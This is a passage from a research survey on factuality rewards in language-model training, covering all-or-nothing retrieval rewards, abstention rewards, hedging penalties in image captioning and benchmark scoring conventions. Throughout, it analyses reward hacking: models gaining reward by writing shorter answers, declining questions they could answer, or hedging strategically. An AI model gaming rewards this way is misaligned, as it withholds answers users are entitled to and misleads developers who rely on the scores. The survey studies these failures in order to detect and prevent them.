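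## An all-or-nothing factuality reward and learned abstention (2025)

A precision reward gives partial credit, so a model can raise it by adding easy claims to an answer that still contains errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if no retrieved document contradicts the answer and 0 otherwise. They used it to train two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real questions from chatbot users. Unlike the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, this reward has no terms for detail or relevance.

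### Which answers earn the reward

For each training question, Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages from these pages that best match the question and the model's answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against these passages for contradictions. This makes training two to four times faster than with VeriScore, which checks claims one at a time.

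Under the verifier's instructions, omissions are not errors, and a statement missing from the documents passes unless the documents contradict it. The table applies these rules to some invented example answers and compares the reward with plain precision.

| Answer | Binary reward | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, all supported | 1 | 1 |
| 20 claims, one with a wrong date | 0 | 0.95 |
| One supported claim | 1 | 1 |
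| 20 claims that the documents neither support nor contradict | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | undefined |
| Empty answer | 1 | undefined |

A model can therefore earn the full reward with invented details, as long as the saved pages do not cover them. The advantage is that true claims no longer lose credit when the search misses the evidence, a common error with VeriScore.

On short questions, the reward alone never favors answering. If a model has probability *p* of being right and the documents contradict every wrong answer, answering earns an average reward of *p*, while "I don't know" earns 1. Only the KL penalty favors answering, because the starting model rarely declined to answer.

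Comparing each answer with its group's average makes this worse when most answers contain errors. If seven of a group's eight answers are biographies that each contain an error and the eighth declines, the average reward is 1/8, and the push toward declining is seven times as strong as the push away from each biography. If all eight answers contain errors, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

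### Results for Qwen3-8B

The table compares the binary reward with two other training methods. The second column gives the average share of wrong claims on two sets of long-answer questions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge the overall quality of answers. The last column averages these two tests and eight others, including tests of mathematics and programming.

| Training | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Ten general tests |
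|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on precision | 53.4% | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward removed slightly more errors than the VeriScore reward and avoided most of the drop in AlpacaEval performance that the VeriScore reward caused. In one example, the model trained on VeriScore wrote general, high-level text, while the model trained on the binary reward gave detailed guidance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the same exploit with their precision term.

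However, the VeriScore baseline was a weak version of that approach because it rewarded only precision, without the relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues say they stopped training once any general test had fallen by more than 10%, yet the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score had fallen by 23%. Stopping earlier might have preserved more quality but would probably have reduced errors less. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 41.7 to 38.4, while the binary reward raised it to 43.0.

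### Shorter biographies with as many correct claims

After training with the binary reward, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0. Correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while wrong claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the model had deleted claims at random, only about four correct ones would have remained.

Of the experiments described so far, this one gives the strongest evidence that a shorter text can lose errors and little else. Roit and colleagues' raters judged only whether a summary captured a main idea, whereas here correct claims were counted before and after training. The count is also fairly independent of the reward, since GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and a smaller version checked them for support. Invented details that passed the contradiction check would count as errors here. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but the win rate,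 unadjusted for length, barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%.

Similar counts do not prove that the model kept the same facts, because it could have replaced specific claims with easier ones. An average could also combine refusals about obscure people with fuller biographies of famous ones. And the starting biographies were so inaccurate that most of what the model could cut was wrong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this last point in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 if reference material supported every claim in an answer and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for poor formatting and up to 0.2 for sparse information. In one version, the checker saw only the final answer. In the other, the model also had to summarize its reasoning for the checker. The table shows the number of claims per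 answer multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test | Starting model | Final answer checked | Reasoning summary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 4.8 correct of 16.6 | 2.7 of 5.2 | 6.1 of 8.0 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 20.3 correct of 22.6 | 10.8 of 11.2 | 14.3 of 14.7 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 7.1 correct of 8.5 | 4.2 of 4.5 | 3.9 of 4.2 |

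On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the version with reasoning summaries made fewer claims overall but more correct ones. On LongFact and FACTS Grounding, the starting model was already right at least 84% of the time, and most of the claims lost were true. The version with reasoning summaries lost about eight claims per LongFact answer, six of them correct. The loss on FACTS Grounding matters most for summarization, because that test also checks answers against a supplied document.

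The deduction for sparse information was too small to prevent these losses. A very brief answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8 after the deduction. Adding three claims, each 90% likely to be right, avoids the deduction but lowers the chance of passing to 0.73. Wang and colleagues then tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Directly rewarding the number of claims increased it but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

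### The penalty and early stopping

Chen, Asai and colleagues claim that a binary reward "inherently resists reward hacking" because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. The claim is reasonable for filler, since adding safe statements to an answer with an error leaves its reward at 0. It does not hold for brevity, because a short answer has fewer chances to contain an error and the reward does not penalize missing detail.

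The paper's experiment with the KL penalty shows this weakness. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model raised its reward by writing brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The paper does not name the model, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because Qwen3-8B kept its AlpacaEval score when trained at 0.001 in the main experiments, where Qwen3-4B was trained at 0.003. If so, the smaller model needed a stronger penalty, as Roit and colleagues' smallest model apparently did.

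Even the stronger penalty is small compared with the reward. Suppose the starting model gives a certain short answer once in 10,000 attempts. A model that always gave this answer would incur a penalty of β × ln(10,000), where β is the coefficient. That is 0.009 at β = 0.001 and 0.028 at β = 0.003, against a possible gain in reward of nearly 1. The penalty is therefore too small to cancel the gain from such answers, and it probably worked by slowing the drift toward them. This makes it important when training stops, and the 10% rule directly guarded against a loss of quality.

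Two further results suggest that a binary score alone is not enough. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested a binary version of VeriScore, which gave 1 to answers with a precision above 0.5 and 0 to the rest, and general quality still declined. They conclude that the method works because it combines a binary score with a check of the whole answer. But Wang and colleagues also required every claim to pass, and overly brief or uninformative answers were a common failure when they trained without a KL penalty. The good results for Qwen3-8B are therefore evidence for the combination of reward, penalty and early stopping.

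### Abstention on short questions

A model can avoid errors on short questions by abstaining. An abstention is honest if the model would probably have been wrong, and evasive if the model can reliably answer the question. Researchers can tell the two apart by making the model answer the questions it declined, but not by counting refusals.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B both ways on PopQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The first three rows in the table come from tests that allowed "I don't know" as an answer. The shares of correct answers and the starting model's abstentions are calculated from the reported error rates and accuracy on attempted questions.

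| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy when required to answer | 20.2% | 20.6% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

The model's accuracy when required to answer stayed about the same, so the rise from 22.3% to 40.2% does not mean that it learned more facts. Amatya and colleagues point out that a model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by declining more often. In their tests on SimpleQA, FLAME, another factuality-training method, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

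But Qwen3-8B chose well which questions to decline. Its additional abstentions on PopQA lost it only 2.4 percentage points of correct answers, whereas random abstentions would have lost it about ten. It got 20.6% of the questions right when required to answer and 18.0% when it could abstain, so only about 2.6 of the 55.2 points of abstention, or one in twenty, were questions it would have answered correctly. On GPQA the share was about one in six, still below the one in four expected from guessing among four options. By this measure, most of the abstentions were honest, although users lost some correct answers.

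The KL penalty probably deserves much of the credit, because the reward would have been higher if the model had declined every question.

### TruthRL's three-level reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average by answering, which is better than abstaining if *p* is above 50%. If abstaining earned *a* instead of 0, the threshold would be (1 + *a*)/2.

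They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages as evidence, and varied the reward for abstaining. Adding the error rate to their truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, gives the shares of correct answers below.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
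| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL more than halved the model's error rate, increased its correct answers, and raised its truthfulness score from 5.3 to 37.2. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but also cut correct ones by 6.1 points. This is worthwhile only if an error is considerably more harmful than a correct answer is useful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that moderate values reduce errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

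The result depends on checking the answers accurately. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged correctness with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. If a checker often rejects correct answers because of their wording, the model is rarely rewarded for answering, even when it knows the answer.

### When abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

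*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three-level reward on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions from Google users, but gave the models no evidence. Its models abstained much more often. The table combines these results with those of Wei and colleagues. The third column is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, both measured before training.

| Model | Questions | Balance before | Correct before | Correct after | Abstained after |
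|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG with evidence | +10.6 | 49.0% | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG with evidence | +5.3 | 48.8% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG without evidence | −4.4 | 40.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NQ without evidence | −16.6 | 38.7% | 34.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG without evidence | −17.4 | 30.6% | 24.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NQ without evidence | −21.5 | 23.0% | 11.9% | 83.0% |

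The models lost correct answers only where they had started with more wrong answers than correct ones, and they lost the most where they had started worst. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups of sampled answers that contain only errors and abstentions. Such groups are common early in training, and training on them always pushes the model toward abstaining. In their least stable run, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning because all its answers earned the same reward.

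Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a KL penalty may not reverse the drift. Let *s* be the probability that a model answers a question instead of abstaining, and *v* the log-odds of answering. The effects of the reward and the penalty on *v* are both multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The penalty's pull toward the starting model therefore fades as the model comes to abstain almost every time.

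Learning to decline hard questions can also make a model decline easy ones, because real models share parameters across questions. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would learn the right threshold, so the formula alone does not explain why a model would decline easy questions.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of questions where answering every one would lose reward on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on 500 questions that the model could answer well. When required to answer these questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so almost all of these abstentions were evasive. When they removed the reward signal for the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, but began again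 after more than 6,000 steps.

The experiment used a mixture designed to meet the theory's conditions and a special first word for refusing, so ordinary training may be less fragile. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because its training questions came with retrieved evidence, which probably kept answering from being a worse choice overall than refusing. To fix the problem, they propose requiring the model to give an answer and a confidence estimate during training, and withholding low-confidence answers only when the model is in use.

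Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but make its reward depend on whether the model can answer the question. Abstaining earns −1 if any sampled answer is correct and 1 if none is. In a first training stage, they reward only correct answers on half the questions, so that the model does not start abstaining too early. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 42.7% of NQ questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the three-level reward.

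The reward penalizes abstention if at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, which is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt would meet this condition 57% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, the method raised correct answers from 11.9% to 26.3%, but wrong answers rose from 5.1% to 24.2%. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the baseline, which declined 83% of the questions, was the better model.

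## Hedging and omission in image description training (2026)

In image description, the picture takes the place of the source document. A model describing a picture has little reason to answer "I don't know", but it can mention fewer objects or call an animal "possibly a dog". Two training methods from 2026 include safeguards against such omission and hedging.

The usual measurements count objects. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,004 pictures and a list of the visible objects in each, including background objects such as floors and carpets. A program extracts the nouns from a model's description and compares them with the list. *CHAIR* is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, or one minus precision. *Coverage* is the share of listed objects that the description mentions, or recall. The words around a noun don't affect either score, so "possibly a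 dog" counts the same as "a dog".

### A reward tied to coverage

In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several earlier training methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes images as well as text. The methods reduced invented objects partly by omission. For example, OPA-DPO lowered CHAIR, a measure of invented objects, from 8.0% to 5.9%, but also lowered coverage from 74.2% to 66.6%.

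Their own method, SARGO, compares each new description with one that the starting model wrote for the same photo. People had already labeled the objects in the 10,000 training photos, so a program can calculate the reward as follows:

1. Factuality F starts at 1. It loses 0.7 times the share of mentioned object types that are not in the photo, and another 0.3 if there are any at all.
2. Let C be the new description's coverage and C₀ the starting model's. If coverage fell, the loss is (C₀ − C)/C₀. If it rose, the gain is (C − C₀)/(1 − C₀). The coverage penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 × √loss − 0.5 × gain.
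3. A gate multiplies F by (1 − loss), so a description that drops half of the starting model's coverage gets only half of its factuality credit. The factuality penalty is 1 − F × (1 − loss).
4. The two penalties *a* and *b* give a score of 1 − √((*a*² + *b*²)/2).
5. A response-quality gate multiplies this score by a factor that falls if the description is less than 35% as long as the starting model's, or more repetitive.

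Suppose a photo contains ten object types. The starting model's 100-word description mentions six of these types, plus two objects that are not in the photo. The table shows the reward for that description and four alternatives, assuming no added repetition.

| Description | Words | Factuality F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct objects, 2 wrong | 100 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 6 correct, none wrong | 80 | 1 | 0.65 |
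| 8 correct, none wrong | 100 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 correct, none wrong | 50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 correct, none wrong | 7 | 1 | 0.01 |

Factuality alone gives the last four descriptions the same score. The full reward puts the 50-word description below the original, so removing both errors does not make up for losing half of the correct objects.

Li and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time. Obj-Hal, in the last column, is another test of object descriptions.

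| Qwen3-VL-4B | CHAIR | Coverage | Obj-Hal recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Full SARGO | 3.9 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Without response-quality gate | 1.7 | 58.0 | 72.7 |
| Without coverage reward | 4.1 | 62.3 | 68.3 |
| Without coverage gate | 4.1 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| Without factuality term | 5.6 | 77.2 | 79.9 |

The model trained without the response-quality gate had by far the best CHAIR score, but Li and colleagues describe its answers as extremely short, with little useful visual content. Its training still included the coverage reward and the coverage gate. The training reward counts only a fixed set of object types, which a model can list in a few words, so the model may have kept the objects that earned reward and dropped most other content. Consistent with this, recall on Obj-Hal fell by only three points, while coverage on AMBER, which also lists background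 objects, fell by 18.

Removing the coverage reward or its gate also caused omissions but did not reduce errors. In both cases, CHAIR was slightly higher than with the full reward.

The reward explains only part of SARGO's success. When Li and colleagues used the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, CHAIR fell only to 7.2 and coverage dropped to 71.5, below the starting model's. The full method also compares each token's probability with and without the photo's labels in the prompt, and penalizes mainly the tokens that the labels do not support. This gives the model much more precise feedback than Roit and colleagues' single score per summary. But it requires labels for every training photo, and news articles rarely come with a comparable list of the facts a summary should contain.

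### Comparing the claims in two captions

SARGO's reward ignores colors, numbers, positions and text in the picture. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) covers all of these by comparing two captions. The trained model, a version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, writes eight captions for each picture. Gemini 3 Pro, a larger Google model, writes a reference caption and also acts as the judge.

The judge lists the differences between a caption and the reference, then checks each one against the picture. The caption, the reference, or both can be wrong, and a correct detail that the reference lacks is not an error. Each error has a severity weight, which is 1 for matters of style, 1.25 for omissions and incomplete details, and 1.6 for false claims.

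Write D for the number of differences, A for the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, and B for the total in the reference. The paper tests two rewards:

relative reward = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/(1.6 × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − A/(1.6 × D)

Suppose the judge finds four differences. The model's caption contains one false claim and one omission, so A = 2.85, and the reference contains one omission, so B = 1.25. The relative reward is 0.38 and the actor-only reward is 0.55. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, to guard against short or noncommittal captions.

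For comparison, the researchers trained the model on a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption. The judge's instructions mentioned coverage and included a penalty for strategic hedging. Even so, the captions quickly became much shorter and left out more facts. On a public test of detail in captions, the average F1 score fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption, and to 65.8 when it did not. With the relative reward, the score rose to 71.5.

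The severity weights control how the model trades off errors against omissions. The researchers measured this on 160 pictures with human-written captions, using the relative reward.

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Gemini made these counts too. Human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. The counts of missing facts are less reliable than the counts of false claims. GPT-5.2's counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.33 for missing facts and 0.54 for false claims. Even with the picture, Gemini overlooked many omissions when it judged one model's captions without the human-written ones for comparison, finding 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80.

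### A penalty for each hedge

If a picture shows an orange awning and the model, unsure of the color, writes "a red awning", the judge will record a false claim, but "a red or orange awning" might pass. The judge is instructed to count such hedges as errors when the picture is clear and to accept them when the picture is ambiguous, but the judge can miss a hedge or be too lenient.

*ClaimDiff-RL* therefore adds a mechanical penalty:

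1. A program counts the phrases in the caption that match a fixed list. The list includes hedges such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be", approximations such as "about" and "roughly", and admissions such as "hard to tell". It also covers either/or phrases about objects, colors and numbers.
2. The caption may contain one such phrase per 90 words without penalty, rounded down.
3. Each further phrase multiplies the reward by *e*^(−0.1), or about 0.905.

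A 180-word caption can therefore include two hedges without penalty. If it has seven, the five excess hedges multiply the reward by 0.905⁵, or about 0.607, so a reward of 0.70 would fall to 0.42.

Some hedges still raise the expected reward despite the penalty. Suppose the judge finds ten differences, and the model can either state a doubtful claim or hedge it in a way the judge will accept. Under the actor-only reward, avoiding one false claim is worth 0.1. At a reward of 0.7, a hedge beyond the free allowance raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 74% chance of being wrong. Under the relative reward, avoiding the error is worth 0.05, and at a reward of 0.5 such a hedge never raises the expected reward. With only five differences, each error has a larger effect, and the threshold is 37% under the actor-only reward and 53% under the relative reward. A hedge within the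 free allowance raises the expected reward whenever the claim is in any doubt and the judge accepts the hedge.

The researchers tested the penalty with the relative reward. The trained model used 1.75 listed phrases per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it, a drop from about four hedges to two in a 250-word caption. The lower average is just below the free allowance of about 1.1 per 100 words, above which the penalty starts.

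Caption accuracy changed little. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a separate set of 3,000 pictures, the judge found more errors in the model's captions than in the references, by 0.52 per caption without the penalty and 0.68 with it. Some hedges may therefore have kept the judge from marking claims as errors, although a difference this small could also be due to chance.

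These results do not show how much of the hedging came from reinforcement learning, because the paper gives no hedging rate for the model before this stage. The model may have started hedging earlier, when it was trained to imitate Gemini's captions. The test counts hedges with the same list as the penalty, so a model that switched to unlisted hedges would appear to have improved. The paper acknowledges that the program can miss hedges.

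### Honest uncertainty and unlisted vagueness

The counting program does not use the picture, so a 180-word caption with seven justified hedges about a blurred photo loses 39% of its reward, just like an evasive caption of a clear photo. Once a caption reaches the number of hedges allowed without penalty, the model therefore has an incentive to state guesses as facts. The judge should catch wrong guesses, but a correct guess stated as fact receives a higher reward than a justified hedge.

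A word list can also match words that are not hedges. One of Li and colleagues' sample captions describes rocks "scattered around the beach", where "around" indicates location rather than approximation. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes a filter for harmless uses of "or", but not for other words. Even people disagree about whether a word signals uncertainty. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports that one of two annotators took "more than" as a sign of uncertainty in a sentence that the other considered certain.

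The list as printed in the paper omits many hedges. It does not include "likely", although captions from SARGO's model contain "likely the ocean" and "likely a Weimaraner". It also omits "many", "often" and "sometimes", which *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* counts as hedges.

A list of hedging words cannot detect broader wording, such as "a vehicle" instead of "a red bus". Roit and colleagues found this kind of wording in news summaries. The *ClaimDiff-RL* judge could still mark the missing detail as an omission, particularly if the reference caption includes it.

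A language model can find a wider range of hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt that extracts any expression of uncertainty from a sentence, including phrases such as "doubt that". The prompt would catch "likely" but would not show whether the uncertainty was justified.

*LoGU* (2024) proposes a way to test whether hedges in text are justified. It turns each hedged claim into a short question and has the model answer it. If the model gets the answer wrong, the hedge counts as justified. The method scores hedges separately from plainly stated facts, so a model gets no credit for hedging a claim when it can answer the question correctly. A similar test for captions could have the model answer a direct question about the color of the awning.

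### Hedged claims in text

None of the summarization experiments covered so far counted hedges before and after training, so it is unclear whether a faithfulness reward makes summarizers hedge more. In their hand analysis, Roit and colleagues recorded dropped details and broader wording, but had no separate category for words such as "may".

The incentive depends partly on how a scorer extracts claims, and several extractors discard hedged statements. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces the extractor Claimify. In one example, a sentence says human activities threaten some organisms, which "may not survive much longer" without conservation. Claimify keeps the threat and drops the prediction as speculation. Song and colleagues' extraction prompt for VeriScore excludes hypothetical statements. From a sentence about the basketball player Kevin Garnett,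 it keeps a quotation and drops the suggestion that NBA history "might have been different".

Vague statements can be filtered out in the same way. The extraction prompt in *Nomad* (2026) excludes general statements and vague assertions, and *NewsBench* (2026) keeps only claims that are specific enough to verify.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats "X reports Y" as a checkable claim about what X reported, even if Y is speculative, but excludes speculation without a named source. Neither rule clearly covers "The company reportedly cut jobs", which implies a report without naming who made it. An extractor might check that a report exists, check whether the company cut jobs, or skip the sentence.

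If an extractor drops hedged claims, adding "may" to the least certain claim has the same effect on precision as deleting it, even though the claim stays in the text. An extractor that strips the hedge and checks the bare claim, as FActScore-style splitting sometimes does, would remove this advantage, but it would also penalize a writer who was right to be cautious.

Claim extractors differ widely in how much of a text they leave unscored. On one set of machine-written answers, human annotators found factual claims in 63% of sentences. VeriScore extracted claims from 40% of sentences, Claimify from 58%, and SAFE, which is designed to extract everything, from 99%. VeriScore's claims covered 56% of the pieces of information that the evaluation labeled verifiable, compared with 88% for Claimify. Much of what VeriScore left out was therefore ordinary factual content rather than speculation.

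## How benchmarks score answers that say little

Developers also use faithfulness scores to compare finished models. A model that answers briefly or vaguely can then outrank a more useful one, even if nobody trained it on the score. Some benchmarks therefore check separately whether an answer is adequate, and others report claim counts or measure recall.

### The adequacy check in FACTS Grounding

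Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, introduced a Google benchmark of 1,719 requests. Each comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a summary, an answer or a rewrite based on that document alone. Three language models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge every response in two steps:

1. Each judge decides whether the document supports all the claims in the response. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
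2. Each judge decides whether the response adequately answers the request, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The response is inadequate only if all three find major issues.

An inadequate response counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" passes the first step but fails the second, because it gives no reasons.

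The first step favors short responses, as any all-or-nothing check of a whole text does. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, 43% of the model Kimi K3's responses in the quarter with the fewest claims contained at least one unconfirmed claim, compared with 81% in the quarter with the most. The share of individual claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%, so the claims in longer responses were about as reliable as those in shorter ones.

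The table shows how the adequacy check changed the scores of six of the nine models that Jacovi and colleagues tested.

| Model | Support only | With adequacy check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, but the average scores in their tables fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The top two models swapped places, and the other seven kept their ranks. The margins of error are about 1.8 points, so the swap may be due to chance.

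The small effect does not mean that inadequate responses were rare. On 450 responses with human labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the inadequate ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The panel rejects a response only if all three models agree, so it can catch at most the roughly 19% that GPT-4o catches. The paper does not state which label these error rates refer to, but if they referred to adequate responses, the panel would reject at least 17% of those, which does not fit such small reductions. Jacovi and colleagues chose the unanimity rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on support.

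The judges saw only the request, the response and a baseline response for comparison, because their judgments matched the human labels best under this version of the instructions. Without the document, they could recognize an evasive answer but would often overlook a missing fact in a plausible summary.

For the second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests and both steps but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested the new judges against human ratings of support but gave no error rates for adequacy. They reported scores only after the adjustment, so its effect on the newer models is unknown. *Thomson* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate new models, describes the adequacy check as preventing gaming by minimal answers. That description is too strong, at least for the first version, given the error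 rates.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues tested whether published gains from factuality training hold up. They rebuilt five methods in the original setups, then trained them all on Llama-3.1-8B and compared them using the same questions and scorers. FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by precision. FactAlign trains on answers and single sentences labeled desirable or undesirable. FactGRPO is their name for the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions and reward some abstentions.

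The table shows results for 490 biographies. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 20, capped at 1 for each answer.

| Training | Claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.472 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.436 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.468 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.440 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.466 |
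| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.019 |

FAITH has the highest precision, but its biographies average three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. Its supervised stage trains on short reference answers, and the model kept that format when asked for a biography. KnowRL made the biographies longer, but most of the claims it added were wrong.

The fourth column shows precision with no credit given for irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% to 46% of the biographies from every method that wrote at length. This filter lowered those methods' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests, although some of the drop came from the filter's own errors. Filtering out padding can also make nearly empty answers look even better. FAITH's answers had almost no room for irrelevant claims, so its lead over the untrained model grew from 2 points to 9.

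Repetition also distorts the counts. In one FactAlign biography, VeriScore gave separate credit for "was a community leader" and "was an community leader", which differ only by a grammatical mistake. In a FactGRPO biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims.

Apart from FAITH's misleading lead, the only significant improvement over the untrained model on any of the four test sets was FactGRPO's 0.017 gain in F1 on biographies after relevance filtering. The gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the recall target from 20 claims to 23. They trained each method only once, mostly with less computation than the original papers used, so these results are weak evidence against the methods, but the problems with the metrics do not depend on how well the training worked.

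### Answers without claims

FAITH's answers to the 248 general requests were so short that most contained no claim. Precision is undefined for such an answer, so the evaluator has to assign one or exclude the answer. Amatya and colleagues set the precision of these answers to zero, which gave FAITH an average of 0.101. When they excluded these answers, the average rose to 0.781.

The two figures imply that only about 32 of the 248 answers contained claims, since 0.101/0.781 is about 13%. Both calculations add up the precision of those 32 answers, but 0.101 is the total divided by 248 and 0.781 is the total divided by 32. The table adds a third possible convention.

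| Treatment of the 216 answers without claims | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | 0.101 |
| Leave them out | 0.781 |
| Count each as 1 | 0.972 |

The untrained model scored 0.618, so FAITH looks far worse or far better depending on the convention.

Whether a benchmark counts abstentions also affects well-known results. Min and colleagues left them out of FActScore, and ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies. Counting those as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model that almost never declined, would fall only from 42.5% to 42.3%, so ChatGPT's lead would shrink by about half.

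For short questions, measuring accuracy only on attempted questions is the equivalent of leaving out empty answers. KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA relies on this measure. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions, this accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, in line with the published gain. But the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

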